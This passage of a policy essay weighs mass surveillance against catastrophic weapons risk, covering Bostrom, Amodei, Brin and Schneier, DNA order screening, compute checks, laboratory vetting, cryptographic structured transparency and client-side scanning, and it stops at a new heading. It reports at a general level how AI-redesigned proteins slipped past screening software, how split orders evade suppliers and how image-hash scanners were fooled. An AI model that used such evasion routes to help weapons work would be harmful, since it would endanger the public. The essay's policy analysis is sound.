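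Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help a despot, and a reader defending him in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* wrote that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism poses astronomical risks. He and Caplan therefore agree that the danger exists, but they disagree about what to do with countries that refuse to join. Bostrom thinks that in the worst cases other countries may have to compel them. Caplan thinks free countries kept past tyrannies short-lived, so compelling every country to join would remove the main safeguard he relies on.

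Whether worldwide monitoring is worth having depends partly on how it changes the chances of devastation and of permanent tyranny. Suppose it lowered the chance of devastation by ten percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five. On these grounds alone, monitoring would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than twice as bad as devastation. Many people would judge it more than twice as bad, since the survivors of a disaster at Bostrom's threshold might rebuild a free society within a century, while a tyranny lasting a thousand years would harm more than thirty generations.

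The comparison changes if the weapon could kill everyone, because people can hope to overthrow a tyranny. It also changes if the devastation would keep recurring, as it might with a weapon that anyone could make. Nobody knows the probabilities in this example. But the risk of tyranny may be as large as the risk the monitoring system is meant to reduce, so Bostrom cannot treat it as a side effect to deal with after the system is running.

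### Replacing the human watchers

Past tyrannies needed many people to watch everyone else. Königs cites an estimate that the later Soviet Union forced between 30 and 60 per cent of its population to inform for the KGB. That seems implausibly high, but even a tenth of it would have been millions of people. Informers get bored, protect their friends and sometimes change sides. The American surveillance system was exposed by Snowden, one of the people who ran it.

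AI could do much of this work without them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes his fears of both catastrophes in this debate. He thinks AI systems may soon be able to guide someone with a scientific degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon, and that an attack could kill millions. He also thinks governments could use AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to reverse, and he says he probably worries substantially more about that kind of misuse.

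Amodei describes a powerful AI system that breaks into computers everywhere, then reads and interprets the world's electronic communications. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so but whose opinions it inferred from other information. A ruler could then suppress small groups of dissidents before they found one another. The inferences would often be wrong, but a ruler willing to punish innocent people could still use them.

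He argues that the need for people to carry out their orders has so far limited autocrats, because many people will refuse to do certain things. Democracies rely on the same limit. Their soldiers and intelligence officers are supposed to refuse to act against their own population. An order that thousands of people must carry out will probably reach someone who objects, but if a handful of people can run the whole system, perhaps none of them will object.

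A tyrant with perfect information would still need police officers willing to make arrests, which is why Amodei also worries about fully autonomous weapons. Until a government has machines that can also coerce people, AI surveillance removes only part of the old protection against tyranny. That part may still be important, since officers who would refuse to fire on a crowd might well agree to arrest one organiser at home.

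Amodei's proposed defences against biological weapons do not involve monitoring the population. He wants AI companies to stop their models from helping with such weapons, laws that begin by requiring companies to be open about the risks, and better vaccines and air purification. He calls domestic mass surveillance with AI a "bright red" line and entirely illegitimate. He doubts that American law is ready for it. For example, the Fourth Amendment would probably not prevent the government from recording every conversation held in public. Sorting through so many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could use them to estimate most citizens' loyalties. Amodei would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

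His line protects a state's own citizens, but he says much less about foreigners. He wants democracies to use AI in defence and intelligence work, including to weaken autocracies from within, and that could involve reading very many foreigners' messages. Anthropic also earns money from such work. The Decoder reported that critics of the essay pointed to the company's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement track migrants.

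In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use a lawful tool. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

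Each side had a reasonable point. If Amodei is right about recordings made in public, a promise to stay within the law would still allow much of what he fears. But voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. The company could change its terms, or the government could buy from a competitor with looser terms. A republican would say that citizens who rely on a company's refusal still depend on its goodwill, though they may be glad of it while the law has gaps.

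### Letting citizens watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks the answer is to give everyone the power to watch. "The Challenge of an Open Society", the opening chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998), describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police, while in the other anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch. In the second city, a woman walking home checks that nobody is waiting around the corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter carefully follows the rules because strangers may be watching. This city bans cameras from some indoor places but puts them in police headquarters, where citizens can watch the people in the control room.

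Brin expects surveillance cameras to arrive regardless of the law, since they keep getting smaller and cheaper. He thinks laws against them would leave the rich and powerful with hidden cameras and everyone else with an illusion of privacy. He believes free societies have stayed free because ordinary people can find out what the powerful are doing and criticise them for it.

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) argues that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. If a police officer demands a woman's identity card, he can search for her in police databases, open a record on her or put her on a watch list. She gains nothing comparable by asking to see his. Schneier suggests treating power as an exponent applied to the information a person obtains. If the woman's exponent is 1 and the officer's is 3, doubling what each knows about the other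 makes the information twice as valuable to her and eight times as valuable to him. The numbers are only illustrative, but if power works this way, equal disclosure could widen the gap between two people.

Schneier wants governments to be open and everyone else to have privacy. He tells the story of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old who shot someone in a New York lift. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and charged the detective with perjury.

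Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that this story supports his view, since it shows a citizen using a recorder against the powerful. He also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to lose their privacy, and predicted that the powerful would write the definition and exploit its exceptions. He argued that people with little power can pool it by joining organisations that investigate governments and companies. He gave the example of a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop on other tables because the people there would notice. Paper screens between the tables would make eavesdropping easier.

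The restaurant example works because the diners are roughly equals and can see one another. An intelligence agency on the other side of the world is more like someone watching from behind a screen, and Brin would say that this is a reason to remove the screen. But Schneier's objection would still hold without the screen, because a citizen who learns that an agency has read her email can complain, while the agency can have her arrested. Brin's organisations narrow that difference in power only where courts and newspapers are already independent enough to act on what the organisations find.

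Catastrophic weapons raise a further problem for Brin's remedy. If anyone could watch the camera above the microbiologist's bench, anyone could learn how to make her virus. Officials would therefore have to keep some of the most important recordings secret, and they could use the same rule to hide abuses. Bostrom's panel of a hundred random citizens is a compromise, but a hundred is still a lot of people to trust with instructions for causing a pandemic. It would be safer to tell the public how many people the state monitored, on what grounds, and how often it was wrong. Citizens could see from those figures whether the programme had spread to burglars and protesters, provided that someone independent of the agency did the counting.

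## The argument for overseeing dangerous work and materials instead of conversation

Some people who fear both surveillance powers and engineered diseases want the state to monitor the few places a dangerous project has to pass through, such as suppliers and laboratories, but not conversation. They favour this narrower oversight because a government that sees only who has ordered which DNA learns very little that it could use against its critics.

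Bostrom suggests measures of this kind, such as background checks and close monitoring of DNA suppliers, although he thinks they would protect people against only some of the technologies he worries about. He would also discourage amateurs from experimenting at home, for instance by requiring licences, and limit access to some of the newest biotechnology instruments and information.

### Screening orders for DNA

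A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The smallpox virus's genetic sequence is public, so secrecy can no longer protect against it, but an attacker would still have to turn that sequence into physical DNA. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer seems suspicious. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order.

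Screening every order is a narrow form of bulk surveillance, but it could give the police grounds for a warrant against a microbiologist who is planning an attack alone. If she orders part of a deadly virus and cannot explain why she needs it, they have a reason to investigate her in particular, without anyone reading other people's email to find her.

Many of the large suppliers began screening voluntarily. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists in an open letter asking the United States to make it compulsory. On 5 November the White House issued a national policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises. NTI is a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and has four main parts:

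- Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked.
- Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
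- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover people without federal funding, who probably include anyone planning an attack with their own savings. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, though they don't have to. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would require screening across the whole American market.

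Other countries could still leave gaps in screening. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

### What screening misses

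*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, gives the views of several biosecurity experts who welcome the policy but find gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them would see anything alarming. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. She adds that many ways of altering DNA do not require making it from scratch.

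In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a study showing that people could obtain the parts of controlled agents by splitting orders among suppliers. They recommend that suppliers share information about their orders. That would probably work better than having each company check only its own orders, but it would also create a record of what a large part of the world's biologists were working on.

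Artificial intelligence creates a different gap, because programs that design proteins can rewrite a dangerous one so that it no longer resembles the version in a database. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some redesigned sequences got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies had sent out fixes before the paper appeared. The software will need many more fixes, since it mostly looks for resemblance to known hazards. NIST is required to test the software, but only as far as its funding allows.

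Even under a good system, some suppliers would not screen their orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 per cent screen, and that nine in ten of those would catch a given dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would then succeed 28 per cent of the time. If she needed three orders, each from a supplier chosen at random, all three would get through only about 2 per cent of the time.

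An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could buy from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that attackers cannot easily identify these suppliers. This makes public scrutiny harder, because customers and journalists cannot identify them either. Regulators could publish totals without naming companies, as long as there were enough companies that the totals did not reveal the weak ones.

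### Checking who buys computing power

Some people propose similar checks for AI, because companies train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips. A company renting out that much computing power could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an earlier paper that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means that inspectors can find a large data centre, its owner can cut off a customer, and both can measure how much that customer has used.

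In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers, and it was still only a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind its reporting requirement. Export controls restrict who may buy the most advanced American chips abroad, but they do little to stop foreign customers from renting them over the internet.

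These checks find people who train large models but miss those who misuse finished ones. Someone asking an existing model for help uses so little computing power that her activity looks like anyone else's. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of language ability also halves about every eight months, according to an estimate Kembery cites. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the revoked order's reporting threshold, could be matched five years later with less than a hundredth as many. A fixed threshold would soon miss equally capable models. Lowering it every year would catch them, but would bring in more universities and small companies, until the check no longer applied only to a few large buyers.

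### Vetting the people who do the work

In the United States, a laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government. Everyone with access must pass an FBI security risk assessment, which searches official records for serious convictions, illegal drug use, ties to terrorism and other grounds for refusal. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, the laboratory must also judge whether each employee is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble.

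The anthrax letters of 2001 show how much damage an insider can do. Hindustan Times reports that 22 people were infected and five died, 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at an army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues still think he was innocent.

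If the FBI was right, checks on buyers would not have stopped Ivins, because he already had the anthrax and was authorised to use it. The laboratory's entry records showed that he had worked alone unusually late in the weeks before the mailings, but nobody saw this as a warning at the time. A rule against working alone might have helped more than another background check.

The case also complicates the argument for overseeing work and leaving conversation alone. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied his medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Some of the clearest warnings were in what he had told his therapists and in emails to a friend about his paranoid thoughts. A laboratory trying to catch the next such employee would be tempted to ask for this kind of information. But if scientists thought that seeing a therapist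 could end their careers, some would avoid treatment, and the laboratory might become less safe.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

States and companies can also oversee the organisations that build a dangerous tool. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI companies to admit "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Before a company releases a model to the public, these evaluators could test whether it helps people make weapons, without reading anyone's conversations.

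On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord brings in more companies, but an auditor may see much less than someone who works in the building, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. How much any of these outsiders can achieve will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they are allowed to publish findings the company dislikes.

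### Whether overseeing work infringes rights less

People who take up dangerous work can usually learn the conditions in advance and choose something else. Airline pilots accept medical examinations that a government could not fairly impose on everyone, and a scientist who wants to handle anthrax can reasonably expect to be questioned. But being born in a country does not amount to agreeing to have one's email read. The scientist's consent is weaker if the rules change after she has spent ten years training, and it does not cover the relatives and friends whom investigators question about her.

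Oversight of work can also be limited to the laboratory. An employer can record when a scientist enters and which samples she takes out, while leaving her free to talk about politics at home. This limit matters a great deal on Lever's account of democracy, because people planning a campaign against the government rarely need to order materials such as DNA.

Overseeing dangerous work and materials also concerns acts more than ideas. Someone who reads about a virus may be curious, frightened or writing a novel, and it would be wrong to treat her as a suspect. Ordering the virus's genes, however, is a step towards making something. The buyer may have an excellent reason, but asking her for it does not penalise her for what she thinks.

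Vetting people is more dangerous in this respect than screening materials, because officials who have to judge character can easily end up judging opinions. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Its hearing examined his left-wing friends and his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. The government did not withdraw that decision until 2022. Oppenheimer had agreed to security checks as part of his job, but that did not make it fair to use them against him for giving unwelcome advice.

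These arguments make a check on a dangerous purchase easier to justify than a search of everyone's messages, but they do not justify every check. The requirement of necessity still applies. If a supplier can establish that a customer is a real vaccine researcher, it does not need to know how she votes or whether she has been depressed.

### Costs to research and to amateurs

A company's orders for DNA may reveal which drug it hopes to make, years before it applies for a patent. Under the American policy, suppliers will keep records for at least eight years, long enough for a thief or a foreign intelligence service to find them useful. Screening also takes time and money. Esvelt expects it to give biosafety officers at research institutions much more work. Large suppliers can spread the cost over many orders, which may be one reason major American companies have endorsed a law covering the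 whole market. Among the risks, Hopkins includes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Some oversight goes further and stops the research. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes an American policy of 20 July that limits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. The policy says that stopping all such work would require further legislation. But research into how a virus might become more dangerous can also help people prepare vaccines. Chan and colleagues warn that suppressing biological AI indiscriminately would lose medical and defensive benefits that are themselves a form of biosecurity.

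Amateurs may bear an unfair share of these burdens. A university researcher can give an institutional address and a supervisor's name, but someone in a community laboratory may have neither. In 2004 emergency workers came to the house of Steven Kurtz, an American artist, after his wife died in her sleep. They noticed laboratory equipment, which he used to grow bacteria for exhibitions, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008.

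Kurtz's case leaves room for suppliers to ask amateurs questions. A short conversation about what he was growing would have burdened him far less than four years of criminal proceedings did. But a rule that allows only people with institutional jobs to buy biological materials would not have excluded Ivins, who had such a job, and it would exclude nearly all amateurs to stop very few attackers.

### Building defences instead

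Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to rely less on deciding who is dangerous. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for *defensive acceleration*, which means developing technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Against disease, he favours cleaner indoor air, early detection and better vaccines. He thinks places that are easy to defend also tend to be freer, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

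Cleaner air would help against many airborne pathogens even if nobody had identified them or knew who had released them. It would also protect people from ordinary influenza, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since these help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. But air filters would not protect crops from an attack, and installing them in most buildings could take decades.

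Defensive acceleration can still involve control. Chan and colleagues list among its proposed priorities the automated screening of people who want access to biological tools, and special access to advanced AI for qualified defenders, so someone has to decide who qualifies. Buterin himself, in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Under this scheme, large AI chips would need a new authorisation every week from several international bodies. The authorisation would apply to all the chips or to none, so those bodies could not use it to punish one company or one dissident, but they would still have enormous power over everyone at once.

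### When there is nowhere to put the checkpoint

The main objection to overseeing work and materials is that a dangerous project may not depend on anything that can practically be monitored. If a bomb needed only common items such as batteries, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, nobody could sensibly ask every buyer to explain the purchase. Defences might also fail. Bostrom writes that the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no protective technology is possible and people keep the ability to make the weapon.

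Openly released AI models raise a related problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Chan and colleagues point out that the developer can then no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw access. They cite an analysis in which 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous biological AI tools assessed were fully open-source. The developers of one open model, Evo 2, had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify Covid variants that evade immunity.

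Someone who designs a pathogen with the help of an open model must still obtain the DNA and grow the organism, so DNA screening becomes more important as control over models weakens. If the model can also help her disguise the order, the screening software will have to improve too. A government that tried to prevent open releases would be restricting what people may publish, which is uncomfortably close to the control of speech that overseeing materials was supposed to avoid.

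Policy partly determines whether a checkpoint exists. If every laboratory bought its own unrestricted DNA synthesis machine, DNA suppliers would lose most of their value as a checkpoint. Selling DNA synthesis as a service, as Bostrom proposes, would preserve the checkpoint, and so would machines that block unauthorised jobs. Governments can still choose either option for machines that have not been sold, and could buy back some older ones, but they cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have already copied.

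## Monitoring designed to reveal only dangerous activity

If a weapon left inspectors nothing to check, a state would have to monitor the general population to stop people from making it. Some writers think a state could do this while learning very little about innocent people.

In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel (2018) explains the idea with the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. She can find out by opening it, but then she also sees the owner's private belongings. With a sniffer dog, she can leave the bag shut unless the dog barks, and a perfectly accurate dog would reveal only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see the dog and hear whether it barks, so it is hard for the officer to lie about the result.

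Garfinkel thinks there is some trade-off between privacy and security, and he does not claim that technology can remove it entirely. But he thinks people spend too much effort debating how much privacy to give up for a given amount of security, and too little finding ways to give up less.

### Searching records without collecting them

Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who has held up three banks. The police suspect that he made calls near all three, so they want to know which phones used the nearest mast each time. In the past, police have collected all the records from the masts, covering tens of thousands of people, and looked for a name that came up three times. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper describing a search that gives the police only the names on all three lists, perhaps one or two people.

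One way to do this uses the fact that raising a number to several powers gives the same result in any order. For example, 5 squared and then cubed is 15,625, and so is 5 cubed and then squared. Suppose a different company runs each mast, and each company chooses a secret power. The first company raises every phone number on its list to its own power, shuffles the results and passes them to the second company, which does the same and passes them to the third. The other two lists also go through all three companies. A phone number that was on all three lists now appears on each as the same scrambled value. The companies compare the lists and unscramble only those values. They do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that nobody can feasibly recover the other phone numbers without all three secret powers.

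Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a paper that Garfinkel co-wrote, describe the general aim of such methods. A system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. They divide this into five guarantees, which would work as follows in the search for the robber:

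- *Input privacy* means that people can process information without seeing it. The police never see the full lists, and the companies don't see one another's customers.
- *Output privacy* means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to other private facts. If the police could repeat the search with any masts they liked, they could piece together someone's movements from the answers, so the system has to limit the questions they ask.
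- *Input verification* means that the information comes from where it is supposed to come from. Each company could sign its list electronically, so that a corrupt officer could not add the number of someone he wanted to arrest.
- *Output verification* means that an outsider can check the processing. A court could confirm that the computers ran the search it had approved.
- *Flow governance* means that the right people control any change to the rules. If the court and the companies each held part of a digital key, the police could not start a new search alone.

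Ordinary documents and inspections usually reveal more than necessary. A driving licence that proves someone is old enough to enter a bar also shows the doorman her address. Trask and colleagues call this the "bundling problem". Their "recursive oversight problem" is that anyone who inspects the watchers usually has to see the same secrets, and could misuse them too. Cryptography can help with both. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency could use such proofs to convince the public that it was following an approved procedure, without publishing details that would help people evade it.

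Suppliers of synthetic DNA might use a similar method to detect customers who split a dangerous order among several companies. The suppliers could jointly search for purchases that could be combined to make a virus, without any company holding a record of what all the others had sold. This would be harder than matching phone numbers, because the pieces of DNA would not be identical and the customer could use several names.

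These methods were still immature when Trask and colleagues wrote. Some needed a great deal of computation, others needed participants to exchange many messages, and general-purpose software was lacking. Garfinkel nonetheless believed that the Estonian government had already used one to find tax fraud by comparing companies' accounts without collecting them.

### Sensors that mask private details

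A search of phone records uses information that companies already hold. In *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*, Walker (2012) considered the much more intrusive step of putting microscopic sensors everywhere to guard against threats to human life from technologies such as genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A later version, *Privacy vs. Security* (2017), calls the sensors "smart dust" in its title. Walker acknowledged that they would seem to erode privacy on a scale nobody had imagined.

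Walker answered that many details of a person's private life are irrelevant to security, so engineers might be able to mask them in the sensors' output. He thought masking might also make people safer, because the public would probably accept the sensors more readily. Bostrom's freedom tags, which blur intimate parts of the body, use the same idea.

It is hard to decide in advance which details have no bearing on security. Some of the clearest warnings about Bruce Ivins came from his conversations with a therapist, which seem an obvious thing to mask. Software can also infer hidden facts from visible ones. The forum essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes a neural network that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for random guessing. Critics replied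 that the network was mostly picking up how people had chosen to style themselves. Even so, a mask that hid everything people said about their sexuality might not keep it secret.

Masking would also protect privacy better if each sensor deleted private details before sending anything, because officials could not recover them later. If the sensors instead sent everything to a government computer that blurred the picture on an official's screen, a later government could turn off the blurring. It would then have an unblurred view from sensors that were installed partly because the blurring made them more acceptable.

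Nielsen wants to find out whether a surveillance system could make people freer. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, through mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards where it does not. The system would have to preserve people's liberties, many kinds of privacy and most scientific research, while detecting and suppressing catastrophic dangers. He doesn't say how to build one. He also doesn't endorse Bostrom's Panopticon, which he thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept, and he suspects that there are alternatives.

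Nielsen takes the idea seriously partly because large technology companies and the NSA seem to have done less harm to individuals than he would have predicted in 2000. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German. This is limited comfort, since people may not know about some of the harm. Without offering these organisations as models, he asks why they have done less damage than the Stasi, and whether better design could prevent the damage they still do.

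Nielsen finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems are poorly designed, because he thinks this leaves designers many obvious improvements to try. Outsiders rarely oversee these systems, the operators seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and there is often no effective competition. Competition may be the hardest of these to introduce. Nielsen also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, and a second agency watching the same people would expose them twice. Competing teams of auditors would make more sense. He cites the encrypted messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when those in charge put users first, but Signal protects its users mainly by collecting very little information about them, so it is not an example of good monitoring.

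### Checking messages before the phone encrypts them

End-to-end encryption makes the problem harder because the company carrying a message cannot search its contents. Police and intelligence agencies have long argued that this keeps them from getting evidence, and have asked companies to build in a way to read messages when the law allows it. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), computer-security specialists objected that such access would make everyone less secure, since criminals and foreign spies would try to use it too.

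More recent proposals leave the encryption alone and use *client-side scanning*, in which the phone itself checks a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by fourteen specialists, several of whom had worked on the earlier one, explain how this would work for images of child sexual abuse:

1. A child-protection organisation turns each known illegal image into a short code, called a *perceptual hash*, that stays the same or nearly the same if someone resizes the picture.
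2. The phone's manufacturer installs the list of codes on everyone's phone in a software update.
3. The phone calculates the code for each of the owner's pictures and compares it with the list.
4. If it finds a match, it alerts the company, which may have someone look at the picture before reporting it.

A program trained on examples can look for new images or suspicious text in the same way.

In August 2021, Apple published a careful design for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. It would have checked only photographs being uploaded to the company's online storage. The code identifying an image could go on the list of prohibited material only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would have learned nothing until a phone had about thirty matches, and an employee would then have reviewed low-resolution copies. Abelson and colleagues credited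 Apple with using some of the best people in the field but still found the design unsafe. Apple delayed the system and later abandoned it.

Their first objection is that scanning creates new weaknesses. Anyone who owns a phone can study the software on it. Researchers needed barely two weeks to extract Apple's hash program from phones that already contained it. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless pictures with the same codes as other images. An enemy could send such pictures to a journalist to get her reported. People can also disguise illegal pictures. In one study, almost invisible changes let 99.9 per cent of the tested images escape detection. A badly written scanner can expose the whole device. Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for all new personal computers in 2009, had a bug that let any website a user visited take control of the machine.

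Green Dam also shows how a list can grow beyond its stated purpose. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for and reported political terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement. A phone's owner cannot tell from a list of codes which pictures the codes represent, and nobody can lawfully publish the originals for her to check. A government could therefore add a photograph of a protest without her knowing. Apple's rule about two jurisdictions would make this harder, but Abelson and colleagues ask what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

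Scanning software also makes mistakes, which matter more when it checks billions of messages. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has used a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that running such a list on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. Even matching known images may be less reliable than officials have claimed. Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that the European Commission put the error rate at one image in 50 billion, while research presented by Bart Preneel of KU Leuven found that the method could wrongly flag up to 10 per cent. The higher figure applies mainly to pictures that show only a face and is not an average for all photographs, but people send many pictures of faces.

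Abelson and colleagues conclude that scanning every phone is bulk interception and should face the same legal limits as wiretapping. They think scanning only with a court's authorisation fits human-rights law better. In an open letter published in December 2026, 629 experts took a similar position on a proposed European law. According to Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?*, they compared scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. They want to limit scanning to suspects whom a judge has identified.

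### The case for scanning

Supporters of scanning argue first from child protection. Levy and Robinson, then senior technical specialists at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ, wrote *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), though not on behalf of the government. In 2021 the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearinghouse that collects them from technology companies, and passed 20,038 to local police. That year more than 6,500 people in the UK were arrested or came in voluntarily for questioning over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admit they cannot show how many of these cases began with a company's report. But they think end-to-end encryption would break most of the systems that produce such reports, and they found no reason why client-side scanning could not be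 safe in many situations.

They answer the objection about false alarms by saying that several people would independently check a match before it reached the police. To prevent anyone from quietly widening the list, they want child-protection organisations around the world to use the same list, with cryptographic evidence of its contents that the organisations could vouch for in public and auditors could check in private. This would make it harder to add a picture secretly, but it would do much less to stop a parliament from openly adding a new category, since the auditors would then confirm that the list matched the new law.

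Levy and Robinson concede that offenders who exchange pictures with each other may use altered apps that don't report them. They think scanning is more promising against adults who groom children, because the child has no reason to disable it. A program on the child's phone could detect that a conversation was becoming dangerous, warn her and encourage her to report it. Nobody else would see the messages unless she reported the conversation.

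WhatsApp has since tested a similar arrangement for fraud. According to Business Standard's *WhatsApp tests Scam Alert feature to flag fraud without reading your chats*, a program on the user's phone checks messages from strangers and warns only the user. The company says it cannot send a special version of the program to a particular person and receives only approximate totals of the warnings shown.

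The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that helps identify abuse images, opposes limiting scanning to suspects. TechRadar's *Chat Control* quotes its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, as calling such a limit a mistake given the scale of the problem. Many abusers have never come to the attention of the police.

The same is true of someone planning mass murder alone, but other parts of the case for scanning apply less well to her. A child may want a warning about the person she is talking to, and a pensioner may want one about a fraudulent message. The microbiologist may be writing only to herself or to a willing accomplice, and neither wants protection from the plan. She resembles the offenders who would use an altered app. Her notes also wouldn't match a list of known images, so the scanner would have to classify unfamiliar text, and the experts who signed the letter think this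 can't yet be done reliably.

Levy and Robinson also explain why the police need more than an alert. They reject systems that examine only patterns of activity and give officers only tips like "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy". An officer could not explain such a tip, and it would almost certainly not justify searching or arresting anyone. Someone has to read a flagged message before the police act on it, just as the officer in Garfinkel's example opens the bag after the dog barks. This also protects the suspect, who cannot answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it. A fair system would therefore reveal something about every innocent person it flagged, however little it revealed about everyone else.

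### Decisions that engineers cannot make

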